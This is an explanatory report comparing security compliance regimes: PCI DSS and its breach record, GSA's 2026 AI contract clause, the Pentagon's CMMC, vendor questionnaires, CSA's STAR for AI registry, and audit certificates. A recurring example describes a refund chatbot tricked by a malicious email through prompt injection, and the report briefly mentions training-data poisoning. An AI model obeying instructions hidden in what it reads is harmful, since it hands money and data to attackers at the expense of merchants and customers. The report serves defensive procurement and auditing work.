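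| Year | Organizations with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Nearly all of these organizations had passed an earlier assessment. In 2013, before the period in the table, the figure was even lower, at 11.1%, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014).

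The low percentages in the middle column exaggerate how far organizations fell short, because one missing control is enough to fail. The average organization in 2023 had more than 95% of its controls in place. If an organization had a 95.5% chance of passing each of 42 independent checks, it would pass all of them only about 14% of the time, and PCI DSS involves far more than 42 checks. Whether the missing controls matter depends on which ones they are, since an attacker may need only one gap.

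The recent samples also seem to be very small. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reported that Verizon was adding about 400 assessments a year to its database in the 2010s. Verizon's percentages for 2022 and 2023 fit samples of 34 and 63 organizations. If those were the sample sizes, the fall from 32.4% to 14.3% was from 11 of 34 organizations to 9 of 63, which is about as large as the margin of error. Verizon suggests that preparing for version 4.0 took up time and attention in 2023.

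Organizations complied with the requirement that grew out of OWASP's list more often than with the standard as a whole. In 2023, 84.6% of organizations fully met requirement 6.5, on common coding vulnerabilities, while 75.4% fully met the requirement to protect software from known vulnerabilities, mainly by installing patches. But much of requirement 6.5 covers training and procedures, so a high compliance rate doesn't mean that the software had few flaws.

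### Companies that passed and were then breached

According to Information Security Buzz, Verizon's 2017 report found that no organization whose card data breach Verizon had investigated was fully compliant with the payment card security standard at the time of the breach.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If compliance offered no protection and 55.4% of companies were fully compliant, as in Verizon's 2016 figures, the chance that none of ten breached companies was fully compliant would be about 1 in 3,000 (0.446^10). Either compliant companies suffer fewer breaches, or investigators judge a company more harshly after a breach than assessors did before it.

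There are good reasons to suspect that investigators judge a company more harshly after a theft than assessors do in an annual review. An investigator knows that something failed and keeps looking until they find it, whereas an annual assessor works from samples and interviews. Some of the standard's goals also make a finding of non-compliance nearly automatic after a theft. In version 4.0.1, requirement 6.2.4 has the stated objective that custom software "cannot be exploited via common attacks". A company that loses data to a common attack on its custom software has therefore missed that objective, however careful it was.

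Results for individual controls are more informative. A Verizon manager told eWeek in 2018 that only 8.4% of organizations with a confirmed card breach had the requirement on logging and monitoring in place. Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) found that about two-thirds of businesses in general monitored access adequately. The years and methods differ, and investigators who need logs are sure to notice when they are missing, but the gap is wide enough that it probably reflects some real difference between the two groups. Broader studies of compliance and breaches have better data.

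Passing an assessment doesn't rule out a breach. The supermarket chain Hannaford Bros. passed its PCI audit and then lost 4.2 million card numbers, which led to more than 2,000 cases of fraud, according to Out-Law News.

The retailer Target is the better documented case. Its chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told a Senate committee that the assessor Trustwave had certified the company as compliant on September 20, 2013 (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*). He explained that an intruder had used a vendor's stolen credentials to get in and put malware on the cash registers. The thefts began on November 27, 68 days after the certification, and affected about 40 million payment cards. Senate Commerce Committee staff identified the vendor as a small heating and air-conditioning company that did not appear to follow accepted security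 practices.

Target then hired Verizon to probe its network. According to the confidential results, which KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained, once inside, Verizon's testers found "no controls limiting their access to any system," including every cash register in every store. A company can let a few patches lapse in ten weeks, but it is much less likely to lose all its internal barriers. More likely, Trustwave missed the problem or its assessment didn't cover it. Target expected the card brands to find it noncompliant, because they almost always do after a breach.

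Target's case is evidence about PCI DSS as a whole but only weak evidence about the OWASP list, because preventing all ten web flaws in the original requirement 6.5 would not have kept out someone with a valid login.

### The trend in injection flaws

A direct test of the OWASP requirement would be whether web applications that handle cards came to have fewer injection flaws than those that don't. The usual evidence, injection's position in the Top 10 itself, is much weaker. Injection was sixth in 2003, first by 2010, and out of the top three by 2025. According to Invicti, the top three are now broken access control, misconfiguration and software supply chain failures.

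These ranks can't show whether injection became rarer. An entry can fall because others got worse, and ThaiCERT's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Highlights Supply Chain Risks and Misconfiguration of Systems* (2025) attributes the latest changes to a shift in threats toward suppliers and system configuration. OWASP also changed its method in 2010, when it began ranking entries by risk rather than by prevalence alone (OWASP, 2013). Even a measured decline would have several possible causes, because modern programming tools prevent many injection flaws by default, including at companies that don't take cards.

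### What carries over to AI lists

A company that buys AI products could do what Visa did and write OWASP's list for LLM applications into its contracts. Vendors would probably respond as they did to PCI DSS, with scanners and courses organized by list entry. If a contract referred to "the current OWASP list", as in the clause Coates described, each new edition could change the vendor's duties. Naming particular controls, such as a cap on refunds, would be safer and easier to check.

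The enforcement behind PCI DSS is much harder to copy. A shop that refuses to meet the standard can lose its ability to take cards, and a handful of card brands set the terms for nearly everyone. No comparable group controls access to AI customers, so each buyer has to negotiate and check compliance separately, and few buyers can impose a fine.

SQL injection also has a dependable remedy, the parameterized query, which the Council recommends in version 2.0. The program sends the database its command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Developers have no such remedy for prompt injection, so a vendor whose contract required it to prevent these attacks would be in breach whenever one succeeded.

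PCI DSS may already apply to some AI agents. Requirement 6.2.4 covers custom software on systems that hold card data or connect to systems that do, which could include the shop's refund chatbot if the shop built it. The requirement covers "injection-type flaws" in general and attempts to abuse an application's features. An assessor could reasonably decide that either category includes an email that tricks the chatbot into issuing a refund.

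## AI security terms in United States government contracts

The US federal government is one of the few buyers large enough to dictate security terms to AI vendors. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other federal agencies order goods and services, so a clause it adopts can reach a large share of the government's suppliers. In 2026 GSA wrote an AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001 in its purchasing regulation, and produced three versions of it in seven months. The first version required contractors to document their systems in line with a NIST framework, while the third relies mainly on specific duties, several with deadlines. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to extend a certification scheme to AI.

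### Three versions of one clause

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on March 6 and covered all contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the draft would have required contractors to disclose any AI system they used in performing a contract and to keep documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

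The documentation rule was a loose security requirement because a contractor could meet it without restricting what its chatbot can do. Other parts of the draft were much stricter. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a contractor would have had to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, both to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It would also have had to provide daily updates until it resolved the incident and keep forensic evidence for at least 90 days. Where these rules conflicted with those of FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, FedRAMP's would have applied.

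After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a second draft on June 17 that covered only large language models that process government data. PilieroMazza, a law firm, judged that the obligations had become "far more detailed and enforceable" for contractors still within its scope. The draft sorted suppliers into developers, service providers, system integrators and system operators. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), these roles followed the NIST framework. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, describe a separate flow-down clause for each role, which the main contractor must copy into its subcontracts. GSA had used the NIST framework as a standard for paperwork in March, but the June draft used it to decide which supplier owed which duty.

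GSA issued the final version of its AI contract clause at the end of September. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that this version dropped all four role definitions. Contractors must now pass the clause on to subcontractors that do AI design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring for a model that processes government data. These four tasks share their names with four groups in an appendix to the NIST framework, so the clause probably still reflects NIST's influence even without the role definitions.

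The final text also cites NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, but only to define an "open-LLM component". The clause defines the term as free, openly licensed software, consistent with the catalogue's treatment of open source. The citation does not require contractors to implement any of the catalogue's controls.

GSA cites a particular edition of NIST SP 800-53, Revision 5, which avoids the problem merchants had when the card standard referred to whatever OWASP guide was current. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) contains GSA's general rule that a reference to a statute, executive order or federal regulation includes later amendments, but the rule does not list NIST publications. A new revision of SP 800-53 therefore shouldn't change the definition until GSA edits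 the clause.

The final version took effect as a class deviation, which is a change to an agency's purchasing rules that its staff must follow before formal rulemaking. GSA had said in June that it might use one. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from October 19. They can also add it to existing contracts, but the rules Koses sets out require them to give the contractor something appropriate in return. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation after another round of public comment.

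### What the final clause requires

The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agent, an AI-enabled document tool or a similar product, if the language model is a material feature and handles government data. According to Alston & Bird, the June draft defined government data as everything the government submits to the model and everything the model generates under the contract. The final version excludes some technical information and the contractor's own background material. The clause normally doesn't cover a contractor that uses a chatbot only internally.

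Suppose a federal agency that charges for permits bought the online shop's refund chatbot. The clause would apply because the model would take in applicants' emails and produce replies. If the agency bought a word processor and never used its AI writing feature, the clause would no longer be part of the contract.

The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors and must show its compliance through the flow-down terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of its own checks. An attestation is only a company's statement that it meets the requirements, so much of this evidence is again paperwork. But the clause also contains duties that an agency can check more directly. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends the clause as a model for private buyers, describes several of them.

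| Duty | Deadline or period | Limit on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Report a violation of the clause | 72 hours | Only material violations count |
| Report a change that makes the model worse | 7 calendar days | The period starts when the contractor identifies the change |
| Give access to a replacement model alongside the old one | At least 30 calendar days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | "Reasonable efforts" |
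| Report that an outside supplier is retiring the model | 5 business days after the supplier's notice | "Best efforts" to give access to the replacement |
| Let the government run its own tests on the deployed system | None stated | "Best efforts" to supply the tools |
| Provide records of what an agent did | None stated | Only steps that the system performs and records |

The March draft would have required contractors to report actual and suspected security incidents within 72 hours. The final clause keeps the 72-hour limit but applies it to material violations of the clause itself, which contractors must report to the contracting officer. A successful attack is not necessarily a violation, because a contractor could carry out every duty in the table and still lose money to a previously unseen prompt injection. A contractor that kept government data it should have deleted would have to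 report this even if no attacker found the data.

The seven-day rule covers changes that materially increase bias, weaken the model's guardrails, or reduce its accuracy or performance. The contractor must describe the change, its purpose, how it was evaluated and what harm the contractor found. The notice is useful because a model can change while its name stays the same. The permit agency's chatbot might refuse suspicious refund requests in May and grant them in June after an update intended to make it more helpful. However, the notice may arrive after the harm has occurred, and a contractor that rarely tests its model will identify few changes to report.

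An agency with its own tests doesn't have to depend on the contractor to notice that a replacement model is easier to attack. Zava warns that without the buyer's own tests, the 15 or 30 days of overlapping access are "just a countdown". If 1% of test attacks succeed against the old model and 3% against its replacement, the agency would need to try about 770 attacks on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software could probably send that many malicious emails in a day, but writing good test attacks takes much longer.

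The right to test covers the system as the contractor has set it up for its government users. A test of only the underlying model would not reveal that an agent's refund tool had excessive permissions. The permit agency could send emails through the chatbot's real input channel and see whether the payment system blocked the refunds. The clause lets the government assess bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It does not name security, so agencies will decide whether to use their right to test to simulate attacks.

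After an attack, the agency could ask for a summary of the agent's intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. For the refund chatbot, the summary could show which email the model had read just before it called the payment tool. The summary is, in the clause's words, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but an investigator can often work without such an explanation. However, the contractor has to provide only what its system records, so a vendor that logs very little will have less to hand over unless the agency asks for better logs before it signs the contract.

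When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything it has built from them, including model weights adjusted with them, and document the deletion in writing. Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained model, and they can retain traces of the text used to adjust them. The March draft would have required the contractor to certify the deletion. GSA's regulation bars the agency from requiring contractor certifications unless a federal statute allows them, which may explain the softer wording.

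The final clause also allows the government to suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed it to do so until the contractor fixed the model's performance problems. If the government terminates an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

### What contractors objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

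Many of the comments were about who should bear the duties. A company that builds a chatbot for an agency often rents the model from another company and has little influence over how that company trains, changes or retires it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to making such integrators responsible for things they could not control. It also found the clause unclear about when an AI system counts as "processing" government data. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flow-down obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so a developer may not know that a government contractor is using one.

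The industry disagreed on a remedy. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted GSA to limit the clause to developers of language models and exempt most companies that only provide services built on them. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued almost the opposite, that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA's final version is closer to Nvidia's position and now defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies something for the contract and handles government data in doing so. A developer that only publishes weights doesn't handle the data, so it would seem to fall outside the definition, which answers much of PSC's objection.

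Nvidia's principle makes sense for confidentiality, since a company that never holds the data can't leak them. It works less well for flaws that the developer built into the model. If someone poisoned the training data, the company running the model for the agency may be unable to detect the tampering, let alone repair it. The clause partly allows for this in its rules on foreign control. Contractors need not pass those rules down for fully open models, whose code and training data are public along with the weights, or for other open source components. The exemption doesn't cover models whose weights alone are public. This distinction is reasonable because outsiders can inspect published training data, although few buyers would have the staff to do it.

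GSA also made allowances for retired models. The integrator must pass on its supplier's notice and try to arrange access to the replacement, but it does not have to keep the old model running. In one of Zava's examples, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that a version of Claude Sonnet would retire on November 30, 2026. If an integrator took a week to forward that notice, the agency would have about 54 days left, enough for the 30-day comparison if the replacement were available immediately.

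The industry group BSA had asked for a broader exemption for commercial products, but GSA's final clause names AI-enabled document and productivity tools among the products it covers. That was probably the right decision for security, because an assistant in a word processor may read far more sensitive material than a public chatbot does.

Another change came from Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. She proposed asking whether a record exists because of the government's use of the model and whether it reveals how the government works, alone or combined with other records. For example, if lawyers at a competition agency suddenly ask a chatbot hundreds of questions about one company, the usage log could reveal an investigation even if no question mentions it. The final clause contains a definition very similar to Tillipman's.

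The most political objection concerned a requirement in the drafts that had little to do with attacks. Models had to follow "unbiased AI principles", which an executive order makes a condition of federal purchases. GSA removed most of this language but kept the right to check for ideological content. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use that right to reject vendors whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology has similar reservations but calls the final clause a significant improvement that provides a stronger foundation for protecting government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, says in the same article that several provisions could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

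### The Pentagon's certification scheme

The Defense Department already requires many contractors to prove that they protect its information. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has three levels. The middle level consists of 110 requirements from another NIST publication, SP 800-171, on matters such as access rights, logging and incident response. Depending on the contract, a company assesses itself or hires an accredited outside assessor. Government assessors conduct the assessment for the highest level.

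Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 orders the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, as an extension of existing schemes such as CMMC. The framework has to cover model weights as well as the software around them. Congress asked for a status update by June 16, 2026. Contractors would be bound by the framework only once the department puts it into its purchasing rules and contracts.

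An extension is necessary because CMMC protects the networks on which contractors keep defense information. An assessor might confirm that only five employees can open the folder containing a model's weights and that the company logs each time they do. These controls are useful against theft, and an AI company could adopt them with little change. But the assessor could approve all 110 requirements without checking whether the model obeys instructions hidden in an email. The new framework would need controls for the model's behavior and for the tools an agent can use, and CMMC offers little to build on for either.

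Building on CMMC still has practical advantages. Assessors, training courses and contract terms already exist, and a company that holds a certificate would not have to start again with a separate scheme for AI. The Pentagon also has power over its suppliers, much as the card brands have over merchants, because a company without the required certificate cannot win the contract.

The main drawback is that the process is slow. The department announced CMMC in 2019 and began to put it into contracts in November 2025. A certificate at the middle level lasts three years, and the company states each year that it still complies. The Claude model in Zava's example lasted about 14 months, counting from the version date in its name, September 29, 2025. A three-year certificate could outlast two such models in succession. That matters little for access controls on the folder of weights, but an assessor's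 finding about how a model responds to attacks could be out of date within weeks.

### Naming a framework or stating duties

The *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to replace absolute duties with a risk-based standard modeled on NIST's Risk Management Framework. There is a good case for this because a tool that drafts press releases needs less protection than an agent that pays out benefits, and fixed duties can burden the tool without adequately protecting the agent. A vendor that already runs a NIST program for its private customers could show the government the same program. A framework also covers risks that a contract's drafters did not think of.

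GSA's final clause makes a vendor's compliance easier to judge than the March wording would have. Under the March wording, a contracting officer would have had to decide whether a vendor's documentation was consistent with a framework that sets no passing mark, and two competent officers could easily have disagreed. Under the final clause, the officer can check the date on a notice to see whether it arrived by the seventh day.

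But prompt notice doesn't make a system safer. If the permit agency's contractor reports within a week that an update has weakened the chatbot's guardrails, it has done its duty, but the guardrails are still weaker. None of the duties in the table requires a contractor to limit what an agent may do. They give the agency information and access, which help only if its staff read the notices, run the tests and suspend the product when the results are bad. An agency without staff to do this might get more from a certificate, because an assessor would at least have examined the system for it.

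An agency could also write a required security result into an individual order. The permit agency might require that the payment system refund only the card that paid, cap automatic refunds at $40, and let fewer than 1% of test attacks of a specified kind succeed. If 300 independent attacks of that kind all failed, the agency could be about 95% confident that the true success rate was below 1% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A real attacker would look for a different kind of attack, so the refund cap would still matter more than the test score. The GSA clause lets the agency run this test on the deployed system, which a reference to the NIST framework alone would not do.

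## Vendor questionnaires, public registries and certificates for AI products

Most private buyers can't dictate a contract clause to AI vendors as GSA can, so they ask the seller for evidence instead. If the online shop bought its refund chatbot rather than building it, it would typically send the seller a questionnaire, ask for supporting documents, read an auditor's report if the seller has one, and write the promises it cares about most into the contract. Most of this evidence describes the seller's organization, and very little comes from anyone who has attacked the chatbot.

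### Questionnaires and who fills them in

The American Civil Liberties Union, a rights group, sends its suppliers its own *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025). For each question, the supplier marks yes, no or not applicable, describes the process behind the answer, and states what evidence exists. The description is more useful than the yes or no because a buyer can check a claim such as "the payment system rejects refunds above $40".

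Many large buyers use a standard form, such as the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) from Shared Assessments, a membership organization for people who manage supplier risk. The SIG covers a supplier's security in general and now includes questions about AI. A vendor normally sends its answers privately to the customer who asked. According to the website State of AI, a vendor needs 20 to 40 hours to fill in such a questionnaire by hand. A vendor with 100 customers who each send a different form could need 2,000 to 4,000 hours, or a year's work for one or two employees.

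Vendors therefore buy software that drafts the answers. Drata (2026), which sells such a tool, handles more than a million questions a year with it. It reports that buyers have begun asking which AI agents a supplier runs, who owns them and how the supplier governs them. Automation saves a lot of time, but it also makes a company more likely to send an answer that nobody there has checked against the product.

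IntuitionLabs' *AI Vendor Security Assessment* points out that even honest answers can mislead, because the employee who fills in the form describes a general product while the customer is buying a specific deployment. A seller with European offices and servers may truthfully say that it hosts data in the EU, even though the customer's deployment sends prompts elsewhere for processing. IntuitionLabs recommends picking a few claims with serious consequences and checking each against a contract clause, a setting the vendor can demonstrate, or the scope statement on a certificate. For the shop, the refund limit would be one of the first claims to check.

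### From a control to a published answer

The Cloud Security Alliance tries to spare vendors this repetition with one catalogue, one questionnaire and one public registry. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) contained 243 controls in 18 domains when it came out in July 2025. The current edition, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), has 247 controls, also in 18 domains, and a questionnaire of 320 questions. One domain, with 13 controls, deals specifically with model security. At least 97 of the controls concern general matters such as buildings, staff, employees' devices and business continuity, so a company that sells no AI could meet a good part of the matrix.

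The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) turns each control into one or more questions. For example, control A&A-01 requires an organization to establish audit policies and review them at least once a year, and a sample question for it is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" The seller answers, adds a justification with evidence, and submits the questionnaire to the registry, which publishes it.

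The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk* (2014), which the customer service software company has since updated, includes an AI questionnaire dated November 18, 2025. The questionnaire uses version 1.0.2, which predates the current questions. If a seller answers yes to the question about audit policies, the shop learns that someone reviews a policy every year, but learns nothing about refunds.

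Control AIS-11 is much more relevant to the chatbot. Its full text is "Establish security boundaries for agents." A seller could reasonably answer yes because it has told the model never to refund more than $40, or because the payment system enforces that limit, but only the payment system's limit would hold against a malicious email.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to request a list of each agent's roles, permitted actions and interfaces to other software, verify that technical barriers enforce those limits, and check the logs for tools that the agent used without approval. For control AIS-09, which covers checking a system's input, auditors should also confirm that the company periodically has testers attack the system and acts on their reports. The guidelines set no maximum attack success rate, so a company whose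 testers often succeed could still satisfy the auditor by documenting the results and making improvements.

### The levels of STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's program for publishing this evidence is called STAR for AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* describes the current options:

| Listing | What the seller provides | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
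| Level 1 | Its own answers to the AI questionnaire | No outside auditor |
| Level 1 with a "Valid-AI-ted" badge | The same answers, with a passing score | Automated scoring software |
| Level 2 | Scored answers, plus an audit under ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both, or SOC 2 | The scoring software and an outside auditor |

The scoring software uses a large language model, according to Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025). The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says a passing score means the answers met its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". Because these are qualities of the written answers, a detailed false answer could score better than a short true one, though the software may catch a seller that leaves out an explanation or contradicts itself. If the seller also used AI to draft its answers, one language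 model would be scoring text generated by another, with no examination of the product by either.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) lets companies answer yes to a control with minor gaps if they document the gaps, a plan to repair them and a target date. This is sensible for a company in the middle of an upgrade, and the published plan is useful to buyers, though a buyer who only counts the yes answers would miss it.

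Level 2 has changed since it opened in November 2025. At first, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire scored by software. An auditor had examined the company's management system, but the scheme did not require anyone outside the company to check the questionnaire's answers against the product. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now describes Level 2 as an independent assessment, and says the ISO/IEC 42001 route demonstrates that additional AI and cloud controls "are implemented and assessed". A recent Level 2 entry may therefore rest on stronger evidence than an early one, so buyers have reason to check the date and the route. The same page confusingly offers a "Level 1 certification" to sellers that have had no third-party audit.

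### Who is in the registry

Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* reports more than 3,400 assessments in the whole registry. That total includes ordinary cloud services, which companies had been listing for years before STAR for AI opened in October 2025. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first two companies to reach the top AI level, in November 2025, and Andesite AI became the third on January 28, 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* (2026).

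The companies listed at Level 1 are smaller and less familiar. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) shows a self-assessment for insurance software from OneShield. The Alliance's *Listings for Critical AI* (2026) covers an Australian software provider, and its *Listings for Responsible AI Solutions Pte. Ltd* (2026) covers a Singapore startup that sells AI governance tools.

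The Cloud Security Alliance's *ClawSecure Security Platform* (2026) shows that one company selling security for AI agents listed a self-assessment in the registry in March. Security Boulevard therefore overstated its case when it called such companies "conspicuously absent" from the registry, in an article whose latest events date from April. But one self-assessment hardly answers the article's complaint that these vendors should meet the standards they help others to meet.

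A company can also be listed in the registry without having answered the questions. Anthropic was one of the first companies to post an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate there, and a year later the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) still showed only that certificate. A shop comparing Anthropic with Zendesk would find published answers only for Zendesk. This is weak evidence about which company is more secure, because Anthropic may give customers similar information privately.

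### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, so an organization can be certified without selling an AI product. In *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), the inspection company SGS reports that it certified Bahrain's Council of Representatives, a chamber of parliament. BSI (2026), a British certification body, audited the AI governance, risk management and project delivery of Accelleo, a company in the defence sector.

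The certificate is of some use to the shop, because a seller with a working management system is more likely to react when a customer reports a suspicious refund and may find problems sooner. The certificate demonstrates that "the management system exists", as the Cloud Security Alliance puts it, but it does not show how often a prompt injection succeeds.

Each certificate also has a stated scope. If the seller's certificate covers an analytics service in one office, it gives no assurance about a chatbot that another team built. The shop can check the scope in a few minutes by reading the certificate.

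### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Software buyers in the United States often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers how they worked over a period of months. The report is an attestation, not a certificate, and its details matter more than whether the company has one.

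AI Agents Global's *SOC 2 for AI Agents* advises buyers to check whether the audit period ended within the past year, which criteria the audit covered, what exceptions the auditor found, and whether the report includes subcontractors such as the language model's supplier. A report for January to June does not cover a chatbot that the seller launched in August. Buyers should also read the section on what the customer must do. If customers must set their own refund limits, the seller could have a report with no exceptions while a shop's chatbot has no limit.

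AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is more specific to agents. The company combines the standard with audits and insurance for AI agents. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, reports that companies can now show the AIUC-1 trustmark on their registry listing if their agents have passed a third-party assessment against the standard.

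Bregkou compares AIUC-1 with the AI Controls Matrix and finds that AIUC-1 fully matches only 28% of the matrix's controls, while ISO/IEC 42001 fully matches 59%. Those percentages would be a poor guide for the shop, because AIUC-1 is designed to leave general company security to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, which accounts for 97 of the 104 controls it lacks. AIUC-1 is strong on the parts of the matrix about applications, models and identity, where the refund chatbot's main risks lie. However, the other seven missing controls include one specifically on prompt injection, at least in AIUC-1's second-quarter 2026 edition.

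Linking audits to insurance could improve them. A certifier earns its fee whether or not the product later fails, but an insurer loses money if it covers an agent that attackers can easily manipulate. Insurers can also compare customers' answers with their later claims, which few buyers can do. The incentive works only if the insurer bears a substantial part of the loss, and an insurer that also sells audits still wants customers to pass them.

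### When the worse sellers buy the badge

The best-known evidence on weak certification comes from the privacy seals that many websites displayed in the 2000s to assure visitors of good privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without a seal, using a list of about half a million popular websites.

Edelman took his safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each site's registration form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Of the 924 sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known seal provider, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without that seal. The difference remained when he accounted for a site's popularity and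 type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or registration forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites (874 of 516,183) and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198). A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

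Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when an offer attracts mainly the people or companies that the other side would least like to deal with. For example, if a cheap badge would bring an unknown AI vendor $50,000 in extra sales but a well-known one only $5,000, the unknown vendor has more reason to get it. If it also has weaker security, the badge will tend to mark the weaker products. A strict audit could remove this incentive, because the vendor with weak security might have to spend $200,000 on repairs to pass.

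TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and received its fees from the companies it certified. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it did not require any member to make a change in response to the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onward. BBBOnLine, a competing seal provider, evaluated applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. That number is small, and a result at least this good would have occurred about 7% of the time if its members had been no better than the sites without its seal. BBBOnLine was also slow, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually stopped accepting new ones into its privacy program.

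TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures, since a site can improve and still be worse than average. His comparison does not show that certification made any site less safe. The two sides also measured different things, because TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict software downloads or the volume of email. Edelman had an interest in SiteAdvisor's ratings because he sat on its advisory board. However, visitors probably did care more about spam and spyware than about the details of a privacy policy.

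The share of untrustworthy sites in TRUSTe's program rose as the program grew. Edelman applied current ratings to old membership lists and found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 members in January 1998, but 3.4% among the 1,554 members in January 2006. That figure is lower than the 5.4% in the main comparison, apparently because the main comparison left out less popular sites. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies, which made the seal attractive to later applicants.

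STAR for AI also began with well-known companies. Its first level depends on self-assessment, as TRUSTe's seal mostly did, and some small vendors present the listing as an achievement. Breakout Learning, for instance, announced its Level 1 entry as a "milestone". The quality of the first few entrants is therefore weak evidence about the quality of later ones, though none of this proves that the listed AI products are worse than others.

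### Why publish the answers

The best argument for a registry is that sellers have to give everyone the same answers in public. Security Boulevard emphasizes the convenience, since a vendor answers once and buyers can compare products on the same questions. Publication also makes a false answer riskier. A vendor that overstates its controls in a private questionnaire misleads one customer, who may never find out. If the vendor instead answers yes to a public question about agent boundaries, and a researcher then gets its chatbot to refund a stranger's card, anyone can compare the answer with the result, including competitors, former employees and regulators.

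Edelman's study is an example of this advantage. He could test the seals because their providers published lists of members and SiteAdvisor measured what the sites did. A researcher could do the same for AI by running the same attacks against listed and unlisted products. But at the start of 2026 the registry had only three companies at Level 2, far too few for a useful result.

But exposure has little effect if nobody acts on it. Outsiders repeatedly found problems at TRUSTe's members, yet the members kept their seals. Vague questions weaken the effect further. "Establish security boundaries for agents" is so broad that a vendor who answered yes could defend that answer even after a successful attack, by pointing to some boundary that held. A vendor that had published a $40 refund limit could not defend itself this way if an attack exceeded the limit.

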